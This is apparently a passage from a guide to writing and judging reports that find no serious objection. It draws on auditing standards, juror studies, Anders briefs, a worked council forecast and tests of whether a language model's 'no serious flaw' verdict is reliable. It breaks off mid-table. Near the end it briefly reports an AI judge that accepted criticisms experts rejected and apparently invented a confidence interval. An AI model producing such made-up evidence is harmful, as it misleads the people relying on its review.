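The test excludes expert agreement, which can be good evidence. An objection is probably wrong if most specialists have examined it independently and rejected it, and Ines may have no better evidence about an engineering question. If she relies on their agreement, she should write that specialists reject the objection and that she has not checked their reasons. The council will then know that the objection has probably failed, and whom to ask about it.

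### What AI developers ask of their models

Language models face the same dilemma when they report on a claim, and two leading developers have published instructions that bear on it.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, but to avoid false balance. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. In separate guidance on politics, Anthropic asks Claude to stay accurate on every topic and to try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, which is a good way to check whether a writer has found the best version of an objection.

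In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) also asked them to answer factual questions plainly and to describe significant views fairly where perspectives differ. On most moral questions, the models were to provide context without taking a stance, but they were to say that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery are wrong.

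Both documents call for a plain answer when the facts are clear, so they handle the objection that global warming is natural the same way. They differ more on moral questions. Under Anthropic's instructions, the right response depends mainly on whether informed people really disagree, while under OpenAI's 2025 text it depended more on the kind of question. The difference matters most for a moral question on which nearly everyone agrees but no human right is at stake, such as whether it is wrong to torture a pet for fun.

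OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then, so that difference may have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On October 29 the company reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and adjusted some default behaviours, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

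The model must still judge whether the evidence is clear under instructions like these, and it can err in either direction. Anyone who asks a model for a null report can ask it to list the well-known objections it considers refuted and to identify the false premise or faulty step in each, without mentioning how many people reject the objections.

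## Choose words that say "I found none" or "none exists"

Ines has searched, estimated what she may have missed and graded what she found, but a careless sentence can still mislead the council about all of it. "I found no serious objection" and "there is no serious objection" differ by only two words, but she needs far more evidence for the second.

### Five phrasings, from weakest to strongest

| Phrasing | Evidence the writer needs | What a reader may infer |
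|---|---|---|
| "Nobody put a serious objection to me" | A list of the people she showed the claim to, and what they saw | Little, unless those people examined the claim and had a reason to speak up |
| "I know of none" | An honest check of her own memory | Only as much as her expertise is worth, since she may not have looked |
| "I searched these places and found none" | A log of the search | Those places probably contain no obvious one, but other places might |
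| "A search that would probably have found one found none" | A detection rate above 50%, with the test or past cases behind it | A serious objection is less likely than before, by an amount the reader can calculate |
| "There is none" | A proof, or a complete list of possible objections with every one ruled out | The claim is safe from serious objections |

Ines should use the strongest phrasing her evidence supports. She estimated that her search would catch between 40% and 70% of serious objections, so "probably" is too strong at the lower end. She should say where she searched and give that range.

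If most claims of a certain kind have a serious objection, such a claim can still be likely to have one even after a search that would probably have found it finds nothing. So the writer also has to give the probability that an objection exists despite the search.

### The two forms auditors use

Auditors also have to word their conclusions to match the work they did, and *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) gives them two fixed forms for this. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote it for checks on information other than past financial accounts, such as a company's compliance with a law. The auditor looks for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the information.

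| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely | Identify the risks of material misstatement and assess each one |
| The organisation's own checks | Consider how it prepared the information | Evaluate the design of its checks and whether it carries them out, and test how well they work before relying on them |
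| If something looks wrong | Investigate until it is clear whether the problem is likely to be material | Reassess the risks and change the planned work |
| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" there is a material misstatement | "In our opinion", the information is right in all material respects |

Suppose an auditor checks the market's takings for the year. For limited assurance, she might ask how the office collects the figures and compare them with last year's. For reasonable assurance, she would probably also test whether anyone checks the stallholders' returns, and trace a sample back to receipts.

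Even reasonable assurance is weaker than "there is none". The auditor reduces the risk of wrongly approving the information to an "acceptably low" level, which the standard doesn't express as a percentage. With limited assurance the risk is higher, but she must still do enough work to raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount. According to guidance from the AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, readers generally need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them.

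An auditor who gives limited assurance has to tell readers that it is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. She normally describes her work in more detail, because readers can't interpret "nothing has come to our attention" without knowing what she did. She may also list the usual checks she left out. If she can't get enough evidence even for limited assurance, she has to qualify her conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Ines can likewise write "I have not looked hard enough to say" if she has searched for only ten minutes.

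### Whether readers notice the difference

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave 110 auditors and 117 MBA students a fictional company's account of its water use, with either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. The students stood in for private investors. Everyone rated their confidence in the account from 1 to 11.

| | Auditors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | 7.52 | 7.38 |
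| Limited assurance | 5.80 | 6.49 |
| Difference | 1.72 | 0.89 |

The students recognised that limited assurance was weaker, but they lowered their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. Ordinary readers may do worse, because the participants had to answer questions about the type of assurance correctly before continuing. The auditors' ratings are only a benchmark, since nobody knows how much confidence such reports deserve.

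Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) tested 436 US investors in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*. When the assurance came in a separate report, investors found the information more credible with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance. When one report combined it with the assurance on the company's finances, the level made no difference. The two experiments conflict on which form people trust more, but untrained readers in both adjusted their confidence less than the profession intends.

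A fuller description of the work may not solve the problem. Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney (2020), in *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures*, compared versions of a report on greenhouse gas emissions. In some versions the auditor had carried out a check considered essential for reasonable assurance, and in others the report stated that she had not. This made no significant difference to readers' confidence, but a positively worded conclusion and the label "reasonable assurance" each raised it.

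Ines therefore can't count on her search log to make up for an overconfident conclusion. If she left out an important check, she should say in the conclusion what the council can't rely on as a result.

### Whether readers allow for a weak search

In *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, Thompson, Scurich and colleagues (2017) asked mock jurors to judge a defendant accused of firing a gun. A test had found no gunshot residue on him. Such a test can miss someone who did fire, because wiping, hand-washing, wind or rain can remove the residue (UNC School of Government, *Gunshot Residue Test*). The experimenters varied the chance that the test would detect residue if he had fired.

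In the first experiment, undergraduates were less likely to convict when the test was certain to detect residue than when it had no chance of detecting it. But a test with a 50% chance had no significantly greater effect than a useless one, according to a summary by Temple Law School. Expert testimony didn't change the jurors' verdicts, whether the expert stressed the value of a negative result or called it inconclusive.

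The second experiment tested 420 people called for jury service, with detection rates of 0%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 100%. If the test has no false positives, finding nothing should halve the odds of guilt at a 50% detection rate and cut them to a tenth at 90%. People were more likely to convict at 0% or 50% than at 100%, but their verdicts did not differ significantly between 50%, 60% and 90%. Thompson and colleagues suggest that jurors give a negative result no weight, moderate weight or a great deal of weight, with little in between.

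With about 84 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a real 15-point difference in conviction rates about half the time, so jurors may be somewhat more sensitive than its result suggests. Even so, when Ines writes that her search would catch 60% of serious objections, she should add that finding none lowers the chance that one exists from about 30% to about 15%, rather than leave the council to work that out.

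Readers may also miss small changes in wording. In Garrett, Scurich and Crozier's *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (2020), only the most cautious conclusion, that the expert "cannot exclude the defendant's gun", reduced guilty verdicts. The first study tested seven wordings, including a "simple match", with 1,420 participants, according to a summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. That testimony was evidence against the defendant, so readers may treat reports of finding nothing differently. But Ines shouldn't assume the council will notice if she changes "a search that would probably have found one" to "I searched".

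### The dispute over "no evidence"

The police can say there is "no evidence" on a suspect's hands that he fired a gun if they tested his hands and found no gunshot residue, or if they never tested them. Thompson and colleagues call the evidence *negative* in the first case and *missing* in the second. People object to "no evidence" because it covers both cases, so readers can mistake a risk that nobody has studied for one that researchers have looked for and not found.

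Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, gives the example of BSE, a brain disease that emerged in British cattle in 1986. Officials repeatedly told the public there was no evidence that people could catch it. This was true for years, but such diseases can take decades to produce symptoms, so human cases would not yet have appeared. In March 1996 ministers told Parliament that BSE had spread to humans.

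A writer can answer this complaint by specifying the search, which removes the ambiguity. Cummings contrasts BSE with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. In 1987, researchers concluded that people could not catch scrapie. They had carried out a 15-year study in France of CJD, a human disease of the same type, and reviewed the world's literature. She considers their conclusion reasonable because the evidence was complete enough and they had searched it thoroughly.

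She also tested whether the public notices such differences. She gave 879 people eight short passages in which an expert or official reported finding no evidence of some danger. The passages varied in how complete the evidence was and how well someone had searched it. The table shows how many people accepted the conclusion the "no evidence" statement suggested.

| Complete evidence? | Thorough search? | Invented cases | Real cases |
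|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Yes | No | 33.0% | 17.6% |
| No | Yes | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| No | No | 10.3% | 20.0% |

These results support the reply, because people were much more willing to accept the conclusion when they read about complete evidence and a thorough search. But every passage gave some information about the evidence or the search, so the survey doesn't show how people interpret "no evidence" on its own. Some of the weak searches were also easy to recognise, since in two passages the scientist had not read most of the research.

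Saying what you searched is still not enough if the evidence could not have appeared yet. In January 1994, England's chief medical officer, Kenneth Calman, said that "on the basis of the work done so far" there was no evidence whatever that BSE caused CJD. In October 1995 he again reported no scientific evidence of a link between CJD and eating meat, and called beef safe. This time he added that monitoring had to continue for years because CJD takes so long to develop, which gave people a reason to treat the lack of cases as weak evidence that beef was safe.

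Ines could make the 1994 mistake by writing that she found no evidence that Sunday markets lose their regular customers after five years. If no Sunday market nearby is five years old, she should say so. She should also be careful with adjectives, because "no convincing evidence" can mean that she found some evidence but it didn't convince her, and "no serious objection" can mean that she found several minor ones.

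### "I am 70% sure" and "there is a 70% chance"

When Ines gives a probability, she can present it as her own confidence or as a fact about the world. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle trace this distinction to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Uncertainty is *internal* when it comes from what a person doesn't know, such as whether she has remembered a date correctly, and *external* when it comes from how the world behaves, such as how a coin will land.

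In Løhre and Teigen's *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain* (2016), people thought estimates of how long a task would take were more reliable when the speaker used external wording. In their *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (2020), people were more willing to accept uncertainty about a decision's outcome if the decision maker said "It is uncertain" rather than "I am uncertain", but they accepted "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone the decision and gather more information.

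External wording might therefore make Ines's report more persuasive, but it would misrepresent the source of the uncertainty. A serious objection either exists or doesn't, and her 15% reflects what she doesn't know. She should write, "I put the chance that I missed one at about 15%." If this makes the council hesitate, it can ask for another search, which might well reduce the uncertainty.

First-person hedges from language models have a similar effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

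Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy. Anyone who asks a model for a null report could therefore ask for a short first-person statement of how likely the model is to have missed something. This will help only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

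### Hedging too much

A writer afraid of claiming too much may quote the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Thompson and Scurich (2018) warn in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* that this saying can mislead people about forensic tests. If Ines's search has halved the chance of a serious objection and she writes that no conclusion is possible, she misleads the council too, because it doesn't learn that the chance has fallen.

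Unnecessary caveats can also make readers doubt the sound parts of a report. When people in Cummings's survey learned that a search was poor, they often judged the underlying evidence more strictly too. Some doubted there was enough research on a food additive, although the passage described 40 years of wide use and numerous studies.

Ines can test a caveat by asking whether it would be just as true if she had never searched. "Unidentified objections may exist" is true of every forecast, so it gives the council no information about this one. Even a true and specific sentence can be too weak. For example, someone who writes only that nobody has found a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis leaves out the machine-checked proof that none exists.

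### Five sentences to rewrite

1. **"There is no serious objection to the forecast."** Ines could write instead, "I searched EconLit and Google Scholar up to 5 March, and Hal and I each tried to construct an objection. We found no serious one." This replaces a claim that she can't support with a description of work that the council can check.

2. **"There is no evidence that shoppers would stay away on Sundays."** A better version is, "Nobody has asked shoppers whether they would come on a Sunday." The original could give the impression that a survey had found no problem, when the evidence is missing.

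3. **"Nothing has come to my attention that casts doubt on the neighbouring town's results."** Ines should write, "I recalculated the town's takings and found no mistake. I did not open its parking records, so free parking may have caused the rise." The council now knows what she checked and what it can't conclude because of the check she left out.

4. **"There is an 85% probability that takings will rise."** The corrected sentence is, "I put the chance that I missed a serious objection at about 15%, assuming that my search would catch 60% of them." This makes clear that the uncertainty is hers and what the figure depends on. It also removes a mistake, because the 15% was never the chance that takings would fail to rise.

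5. **"It cannot be excluded that further objections may exist."** If Ines has checked every stallholder's Sunday commitments, she can write, "I would almost certainly have noticed if several stallholders were unable to trade on Sundays. I could easily have missed a change in shoppers' habits." This replaces a caveat that applies to any forecast with one that gives the council a specific question to ask.

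## Write the report: a legal model and a worked example

Ines now has all her material and must set it out so that the council can check it. American defence lawyers have faced the same task for more than fifty years. When a court appoints a lawyer for a convicted defendant who can't afford one, and the lawyer finds no arguable ground for an appeal, she usually tells the appeal court so in a document called an Anders brief. It is a null report about the trial, and if it is wrong, the defendant may stay in prison for no good reason.

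### Why "no merit" was not enough

The name comes from Charlie Anders, whom a California court convicted of possessing marijuana. His appointed lawyer visited him, explained his views and wrote to the appeal court, "I am of the opinion that there is no merit to the appeal." Duggan and Moeller reproduce the letter in *Make Way for the ABA* (2001). The court refused to give Anders another lawyer, so he argued his own appeal and lost in January 1959.

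In *Anders v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1967) ruled that the lawyer's "bare conclusion" was not enough, because it left Anders to fend for himself and gave the judges only the trial record to work from. Under the better procedure the Court described, a lawyer who finds an appeal "wholly frivolous" asks permission to withdraw and files a brief pointing to anything in the record that might arguably support the appeal. The defendant gets a copy and time to add points of his own. The judges then examine the whole proceedings themselves, and if they find an arguable point, they give the defendant a lawyer to argue it.

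The Sixth Circuit's *Notes on Anders Cases*, a federal appeals court's guidance for the lawyers who appear before it, warn that a proper Anders brief can take more work than an ordinary one. The lawyer has to order and read the transcripts, from jury selection to sentencing. Her brief must state the facts, with references to the record, and present at least one potentially arguable issue, with legal analysis. She can't simply ask whether any such issue exists, because that would be no better than the letter in Anders's case.

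They also warn lawyers not to confuse "frivolous" with "likely to lose". An appeal is frivolous only if it has no basis in law or fact, so a lawyer who can't tell whether an objection holds has to argue it, even though it may well fail. Ines's standard is less strict, since she can list an objection as unresolved and still report that she found no serious one.

### Whether to give reasons

Wisconsin went further and required lawyers to explain why each issue lacked merit. Ellis McCoy's lawyer gave four arguments for overturning the conviction and said the appeal was frivolous, but he refused to explain why because he thought that would mean arguing against his own client. In *McCoy v. Court of Appeals of Wisconsin* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court called his brief "schizophrenic" and upheld the state's rule. It said that judges have to decide whether the lawyer searched diligently and reached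 the right conclusion, and that the lawyer's reasons help them decide both. A lawyer may also discover while writing the reasons that an argument is better than she thought. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Rule (No merit reports)* still requires lawyers to give these reasons.

In California, by contrast, lawyers summarise the case with references to the record, but say nothing about its merits and ask the judges to look for arguable issues. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four in *Smith, Warden v. Robbins* (2000), ruling that states may use procedures other than the one in *Anders* as long as they adequately protect the defendant's right to a lawyer on appeal. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, suggested that one-sided reasons might predispose judges to agree with them, and that a lawyer who picks the wrong issues might distract judges from better ones. Justice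 John Paul Stevens disagreed. As a lawyer and a judge, he had often found that writing out the reasons for an opinion led him to a different one.

Thomas and Stevens could both be right, because Stevens was describing how reasons affect the person who writes them, and Thomas was describing how they affect the next person to look. Ines can get the benefit without the risk if she writes out her reasons in full but doesn't show them to Marek until he has finished his own search.

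### Objections to the Anders brief

Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Anders*, thought the new requirement contradicted itself. If the record contained an arguable issue, the appeal would not be frivolous, and the lawyer would not have called it frivolous. The only reason he could see for requiring the extra brief was that the majority distrusted appointed lawyers.

Justice David Souter gave a good reply in his dissent in *Smith v. Robbins*. He read *Anders* as requiring lawyers to identify the points that come *closest* to being worth an appeal, even if the best of them falls short. A lawyer can name the strongest objection without conceding that it is any good. Judges can also want to check a lawyer's work without distrusting her. In *People v. Von Staich* (1980), judges on the California Court of Appeal complained about having to reread an entire record after a lawyer they trusted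 had already examined it. But an honest lawyer can still miss things, and the judges' trust in her honesty was not evidence of how often she did.

#### Looking without wanting to find anything

Souter worried mainly about motive. A defence lawyer reads the record with what Souter called "an advocate's eye", looking for any ground for attacking the conviction. He thought a judge's neutral reading could not make up for a lawyer who hadn't looked for one.

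In *No-Merit Briefs Undermine the Adversary Process in Criminal Appeals* (2001), Hodgkinson describes helping an Arizona judge review no-merit briefs by checking standard points in each case. He later spent more than two years as an appeal lawyer in Kansas, where the courts don't accept such briefs, so he had to find something to argue every time. When he returned to the Arizona court, he could find an arguable issue in almost every case, although some of the lawyers who had found none had ten times his experience.

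In one of his Kansas cases, about possession of cocaine, he saw no good issue on first reading. He had to file something, so he started writing, and noticed a problem with the police search. The trial lawyer had never raised it, which would normally have ruled it out, but the appeals court made an exception and reversed the conviction.

Hodgkinson's account is one lawyer's recollection, in an essay against no-merit briefs. He also admits that his time in Kansas may have lowered his threshold for calling an issue arguable. If so, some of the issues he found on his return may have been false alarms. The cocaine case is better evidence, because a court agreed with him. Ines already favours the move, so she should give at least one search to somebody who wants the plan to fail.

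#### Three lawyers, or no null report at all

Pollis (2019), in *Fixing the Broken System of Assessing Criminal Appeals for Frivolousness*, proposes that the first lawyer could withdraw only if three competent lawyers, including the first, all agreed that there was no basis for an appeal. They would be paid well enough to do the job properly. Two more searches by defence lawyers would replace the court's neutral review of the record, so judges would no longer have to do an advocate's work.

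Three lawyers are better than one, but they would all work from the same record and, like Ines, Marek and Hal, could share a blind spot. The proposal would probably work better if the second and third lawyers didn't know what the first had concluded.

Duggan and Moeller prefer to abolish the null report. Under the approach the American Bar Association proposed in 1967, the lawyer files an ordinary brief with the best arguments available, without giving her opinion of them, and leaves the judges to decide. Missouri and Colorado adopted this approach in 1971. Idaho's supreme court reached a similar rule in 1977, reasoning that a request to withdraw harms the defendant and takes longer to handle than simply deciding a weak appeal.

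That makes sense for a lawyer, who owes her client loyalty, but Ines has no client. If she gave the council the best case against a Sunday market without saying she thought it was weak, she would be withholding something the council needs.

### How often lawyers miss an issue

We could estimate how reliable these null reports are if courts counted how often they found an issue that a lawyer had missed. The closest thing to a count is a lower court's recollection, which the California Supreme Court quoted in *In re Sade C.* (1996). The lower court had made such reviews for more than a decade in appeals by parents over the custody of their children, and to the best of its recollection, it had never found an unargued issue that deserved further attention.

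That could mean that the lawyers missed almost nothing, or that the judges did not notice what they missed. Suppose the court reviewed 300 appeals and the lawyers missed an issue in 15 of them. If the judges had a 50% chance of noticing each one, they would almost certainly have found some. With a 5% chance, they would have found none 46% of the time. Hodgkinson thought that courts dealt with most no-merit appeals "quite cursorily", though he had also seen Arizona courts reverse convictions in appeals that lawyers had first submitted as having no merit. So the rate isn't zero, but nobody can work it out from these recollections.

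### Ines's report

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Court of Appeals No Merit Brief and Certification* (2025) is a blank form that covers the issues, the case, the facts, the argument and the conclusion, in that order. Ines can use much the same order if she adds how she searched and what she may have missed.

Like Hodgkinson, she learns something by writing. She gets as far as "Free parking does not explain the neighbouring town's rise, because" and can't finish the sentence. She finally opens the town's parking records, which she has had for weeks. She also phones the market manager who never answered her email, and he sends his second-year figures and a survey of his shoppers. The survey shows that competition between the two markets is a stronger objection than the one about Hal's fish.

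> **Forecast for a Sunday market. Report to the council, 10 March 2026**
>
> **Claim.** If the council opens the car park by the square on Sundays, moving the weekly market from Saturday to Sunday will raise the stallholders' total takings, after inflation, over the first two years. I added the car park condition on 27 February, when a baker told me that the car park is shut on Sundays. That is a serious objection to my original wording of 20 February.
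>
> **Grounds.** When the neighbouring town moved its market to Sunday, takings per stall rose by 12% in the first year, or about 9% after inflation, and kept pace with prices in the second. The number of stalls did not change.
>
> **What I would have counted as serious.** On 20 February I wrote that I would withdraw or weaken the claim if the neighbouring town's rise was below 5% after inflation, if something other than the move explained it, or if a difference between the towns would probably cancel our gain.
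>
> **Attempts to construct an objection.** Before reading anything on the subject, I spent three hours on 26 February and one hour on 2 March questioning each premise and the step from their town to ours. Hal, who runs the fish stall and would rather stay on Saturdays, spent 20 minutes on 3 March without seeing my list.
>
> **Search of the literature.** I searched EconLit and Google Scholar up to 5 March with nine queries, listed in the appendix, and followed citations from the three closest studies. Marek searched other databases separately. I spent 14 hours and he spent six. I read 40 items in full, but only two tested what happens when a market changes its day. Neither found a fall in takings. Marek and I found 16 items critical of Sunday trading, about 80% of what we estimate exists, and none is a serious objection to this claim.
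>
> **Strongest objection: minor.** Our market would compete with the neighbouring town's. In its survey last autumn, 12 of 400 shoppers (3%) said they also use our Saturday market. The two markets are about the same size, so losing all those shoppers would cost us about three of the nine percentage points, or five at the top of the survey's margin of error.
>
> **Other minor objections.** Hal could not get fresh fish for a Sunday, which might cost the market two points. Losing regulars who go to church might cost one more, though that figure is a guess. If all three objections hold, about three of the nine points remain. If you would move the market only for a larger rise, the three together are a serious objection. Marek graded the list without seeing my grades and agreed, except that he left the churchgoers unresolved.
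>
> **Failed objections you may have heard.** A letter in the local paper said that no buses run on Sundays, but it relied on last year's timetable. During market hours the buses are now as frequent as on Saturdays. Some people credit free parking for the neighbouring town's rise, but its records show the same charges before and after the move.
>
> **What I may have missed.** Of the council's last 100 forecasts, 30 had a serious objection. I think our searches would catch between 40% and 70% of such objections, and I assume that they raise no false alarms. That leaves a chance of between 11% and 20% that one exists. I lean towards 20%, because I did not think of the car park myself. These figures do not allow for mistakes in grading. Nobody has asked our shoppers whether they would come on a Sunday.
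>
> **What would change my conclusion.** I would look again if a survey suggested that our shoppers would spend less, if another Sunday market opened nearby, or if the bus company cut its Sunday service. The present timetable ends in December, so this report will need a new check after that.

A councillor who disagrees with Ines can see where to start. The councillor can ask for the appendix and try another query, replace the 30% with another figure, or decide that a rise of three points isn't worth the trouble.

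#### The same report in conversation

If a councillor stops Ines in the corridor, she can say:

> "I expect the market to take more money if we open the car park on Sundays. After about three days' work between us, the worst problem we found was some competition from next door. There's perhaps a one-in-five chance that we missed something serious, and nobody has asked the shoppers yet."

Ines will be tempted to drop the second sentence. Without it, the councillor may remember only that Ines looked into the plan and it was fine.

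### What to leave out when little is at stake

California's courts do less checking in some appeals than in others. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, when a defendant appeals against a refusal to reopen his case after conviction, the judges don't have to search the whole record. They tell him that his lawyer found no arguable issue and invite him to file his own brief.

A court may have reason to drop a check even when the stakes are high. In *Sade C.*, parents stood to lose their children, yet the California Supreme Court declined to require an Anders review. It thought the review would hardly ever find an error, while the delay could harm a child waiting for a settled home. Justice Joyce Kennard dissented, noting that almost every other state to consider the question had decided it differently. The majority's reasoning is sound if the review finds almost nothing, but part of its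 evidence for that was the lower court's recollection.

Suppose Ines only has to decide where to put a new noticeboard, which she could move later. She can leave out the query log, the second grader, the failed objections and the numerical probability. She should still state the exact claim, briefly describe her search and give the strongest objection: "I think the board should go by the fountain. I thought about it for ten minutes and asked Hal, and the best objection is that it would get in the way of his queue." Somebody can then tell her if the objection matters more than she thought.

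### When a report expires

By the time his case reached the Supreme Court, Anders was complaining that the prosecutor and the judge had commented on his refusal to testify, which the Court had forbidden in another case in 1965. Stewart pointed out that nobody had found a more serious fault in the trial, and that the appeal court had upheld the conviction six years before that ruling. The lawyer's letter may therefore have been reasonable when he wrote it and out of date by 1965. Hodgkinson observes that every settled rule had a first case, so a more determined lawyer could have argued for the new rule in 1959.

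A null report can go out of date because the facts change, as they would if the Sunday bus service were cut. It can also go out of date because somebody learns something new, since a better study of Sunday markets might reveal an objection that existed all along. Ines can name the changes she expects, as she did with the timetable, but she also needs to allow for those she can't foresee.

Suppose each year 5% of forecasts with no serious objection acquire one because circumstances change. If the chance of a serious objection was 20% when Ines wrote her report, it would be 24% after one year (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) and 28% after two. The council could accept that risk for a noticeboard, but probably not for a contract it can't cancel. A literature search may need repeating within months in a field where new results appear every week, whereas a machine-checked proof with a correctly worded statement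 doesn't go out of date.

The report is current only up to the date of the last search. If Ines changes "10 March 2026" to "10 March 2027" without searching again, she makes the report look more current than it is.

### How to judge somebody else's report

1. **The verdict is bare.** Ask for the strongest objection the writer found. Judges can fall short here too. In *United States of America v. Jeffrey Aronofsky*, a federal appeals court announced that its "independent review of the entire record" had shown the defendant's lawyer to be right. Other opinions use the same formula almost word for word, so a reader can't tell from it what the judges considered.

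2. **The writer claims to have worked hard but has no record.** "After an exhaustive review" is easy to write after a short one. Ask for the queries, the dates and a list of what the writer read, then repeat one of the searches. If no record exists, treat the search as a quick one.

3. **The list of objections is long but trivial.** Twelve complaints about spelling can make a search look thorough when it never touched the argument. Before reading the list, write down the first serious worry that occurs to you. If it isn't there, ask about it, and be more suspicious if the writer has never considered it.

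4. **The claim changed after the search.** Ask for the original wording and its date, and find out which objection led the writer to change it. Check too that nobody is still using the old version. If a councillor quotes Ines's forecast without the condition about the car park, the report no longer supports what he says.

5. **The verdict is stale.** Find the date of the last search, which may be much earlier than the date on the cover. Then ask what has happened since that could have created an objection or revealed one. If the writer named the facts that the conclusion depends on, check those first. You may need only a telephone call to the bus company.

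## Test whether a language model's "no serious flaw" can be relied on

Before Ines sends her report to the council, she pastes it into a language model, asks whether it contains a serious flaw, and gets the reply "no serious flaw." That reply is another null report, and she doesn't know how often this model misses serious flaws in forecasts about markets. She can find out by testing it on arguments whose faults she already knows.

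### How to run the test

She can test the model on forecasts from the council's archive. Of the last 100, 30 had a serious objection, and the model has probably never seen any of them. A famous argument would make a worse test, because the model may remember the published objections.

1. Collect sound and flawed arguments of the kind you want the model to check, at full length. Remove anything that somebody added later, such as the actual takings or a note in the margin.
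2. Ask two people who know the subject to decide separately whether each argument has a serious flaw and, if so, what it is. Set aside the arguments on which they can't agree, and report how many there were.
3. Give the model one argument per session. Ask for a verdict ("serious flaw" or "no serious flaw"), the strongest objection, and the probability that a serious flaw exists. It should give all three even when it finds no serious flaw.
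4. From the verdicts and labels, work out how many flawed arguments the model passed, how many sound ones it rejected, and what share of its "no serious flaw" verdicts were wrong. Then compare its stated probabilities with the labels, using those verdicts alone.
5. Keep some arguments back. If you reword the prompt to get better results, run the final version on arguments you haven't used.

If Ines has too few flawed forecasts, she can plant errors in sound ones and test the model on both versions, as Zubeldia and colleagues did. She should repeat the test whenever the company replaces the model.

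### Why accuracy can hide a bad null report

Suppose two models each give the right verdict on 82 of the 100 forecasts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed forecasts it rejects, out of 30 | 12 | 27 |
| Sound forecasts it passes, out of 70 | 70 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| "No serious flaw" verdicts | 88 | 58 |
| How many of those are wrong | 18 (20%) | 3 (5%) |

Ines wants to know about the last row. Accuracy doesn't show this, because Model A gets full credit for passing sound forecasts, which a model can do by passing nearly everything. Model B is much better for her purpose, though she would have to look into 15 objections that turn out to be false. The error rate based on three wrong verdicts out of 58 is a rough estimate, with a 95% range of about 1% to 14%.

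The share in the last row also depends on what fraction of the test's arguments were flawed. If Ines tests an even mix of sound and flawed forecasts, she should put the test's two error rates into the formula for residual probability, with her own prior of 30%.

To draw the calibration curve, she takes only the "no serious flaw" verdicts, groups them by the probability the model gave, and calculates the share of claims in each group that had a serious flaw. If Model A put the chance of a serious flaw at 5% in all 88 of its "no serious flaw" verdicts, the curve would be a single point, with 5% stated and 20% observed. Including the "serious flaw" verdicts could hide this gap, because a model may correctly assign high probabilities to the obvious flaws it catches.

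### Score the reason separately from the verdict

A model can reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. Suppose an old forecast failed because it counted the same visitors twice, and the model rejects it for ignoring the weather, which the forecast covers on page three. An accuracy score would count that verdict as correct. But Ines would turn to page three, see that the objection fails, and report that she had found nothing serious, because the model missed the double counting.

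Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, measured the difference with 300 short proofs in a simple formal logic, labeled using a program that checks proofs. GPT-4o gave the right yes-or-no verdict on 51% of the proofs, but its score fell to 23% when it also had to identify the first error and its type. OpenAI's o3 scored 92% and 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% and 94%. The gap is small for the best models on this task, but Ines can't assume it is small for market forecasts.

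Someone has to judge whether the model's objection is the real one. A second model can do much of this work, but it needs supervision. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judge accepted 13 criticisms of scientific papers that two experts had both rejected, apparently because the criticisms used precise technical language. In one case the judge cited a confidence interval whose lower bound was above its upper bound, which it seems to have made up. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge flagged. For the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human proof and wrongly concluded that a case was missing.

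Ines can borrow a rule from *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) for objections that something is missing. An AI checker may call such an objection refuted only if it quotes at least eight consecutive words from the paper and a program confirms that the quotation is there. The checker may uphold the objection only if it lists at least three terms it searched for.

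### What VerifierBench found

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in mathematics. One part, VerifierBench, contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Experts marked errors in each proof as fatal if they invalidated the whole argument, or recoverable if they needed only a small correction or a little more justification. The experts read every proof to the end because a minor error often comes before the fatal one.

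Each model then classified proofs as valid or invalid and gave reasons. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, compared those reasons with the experts' notes, and its scores agreed with human scores 96.7% of the time. The last column below is calculated from the first two, assuming a collection in which half the proofs are invalid.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons | Chance of a fatal error after acceptance |
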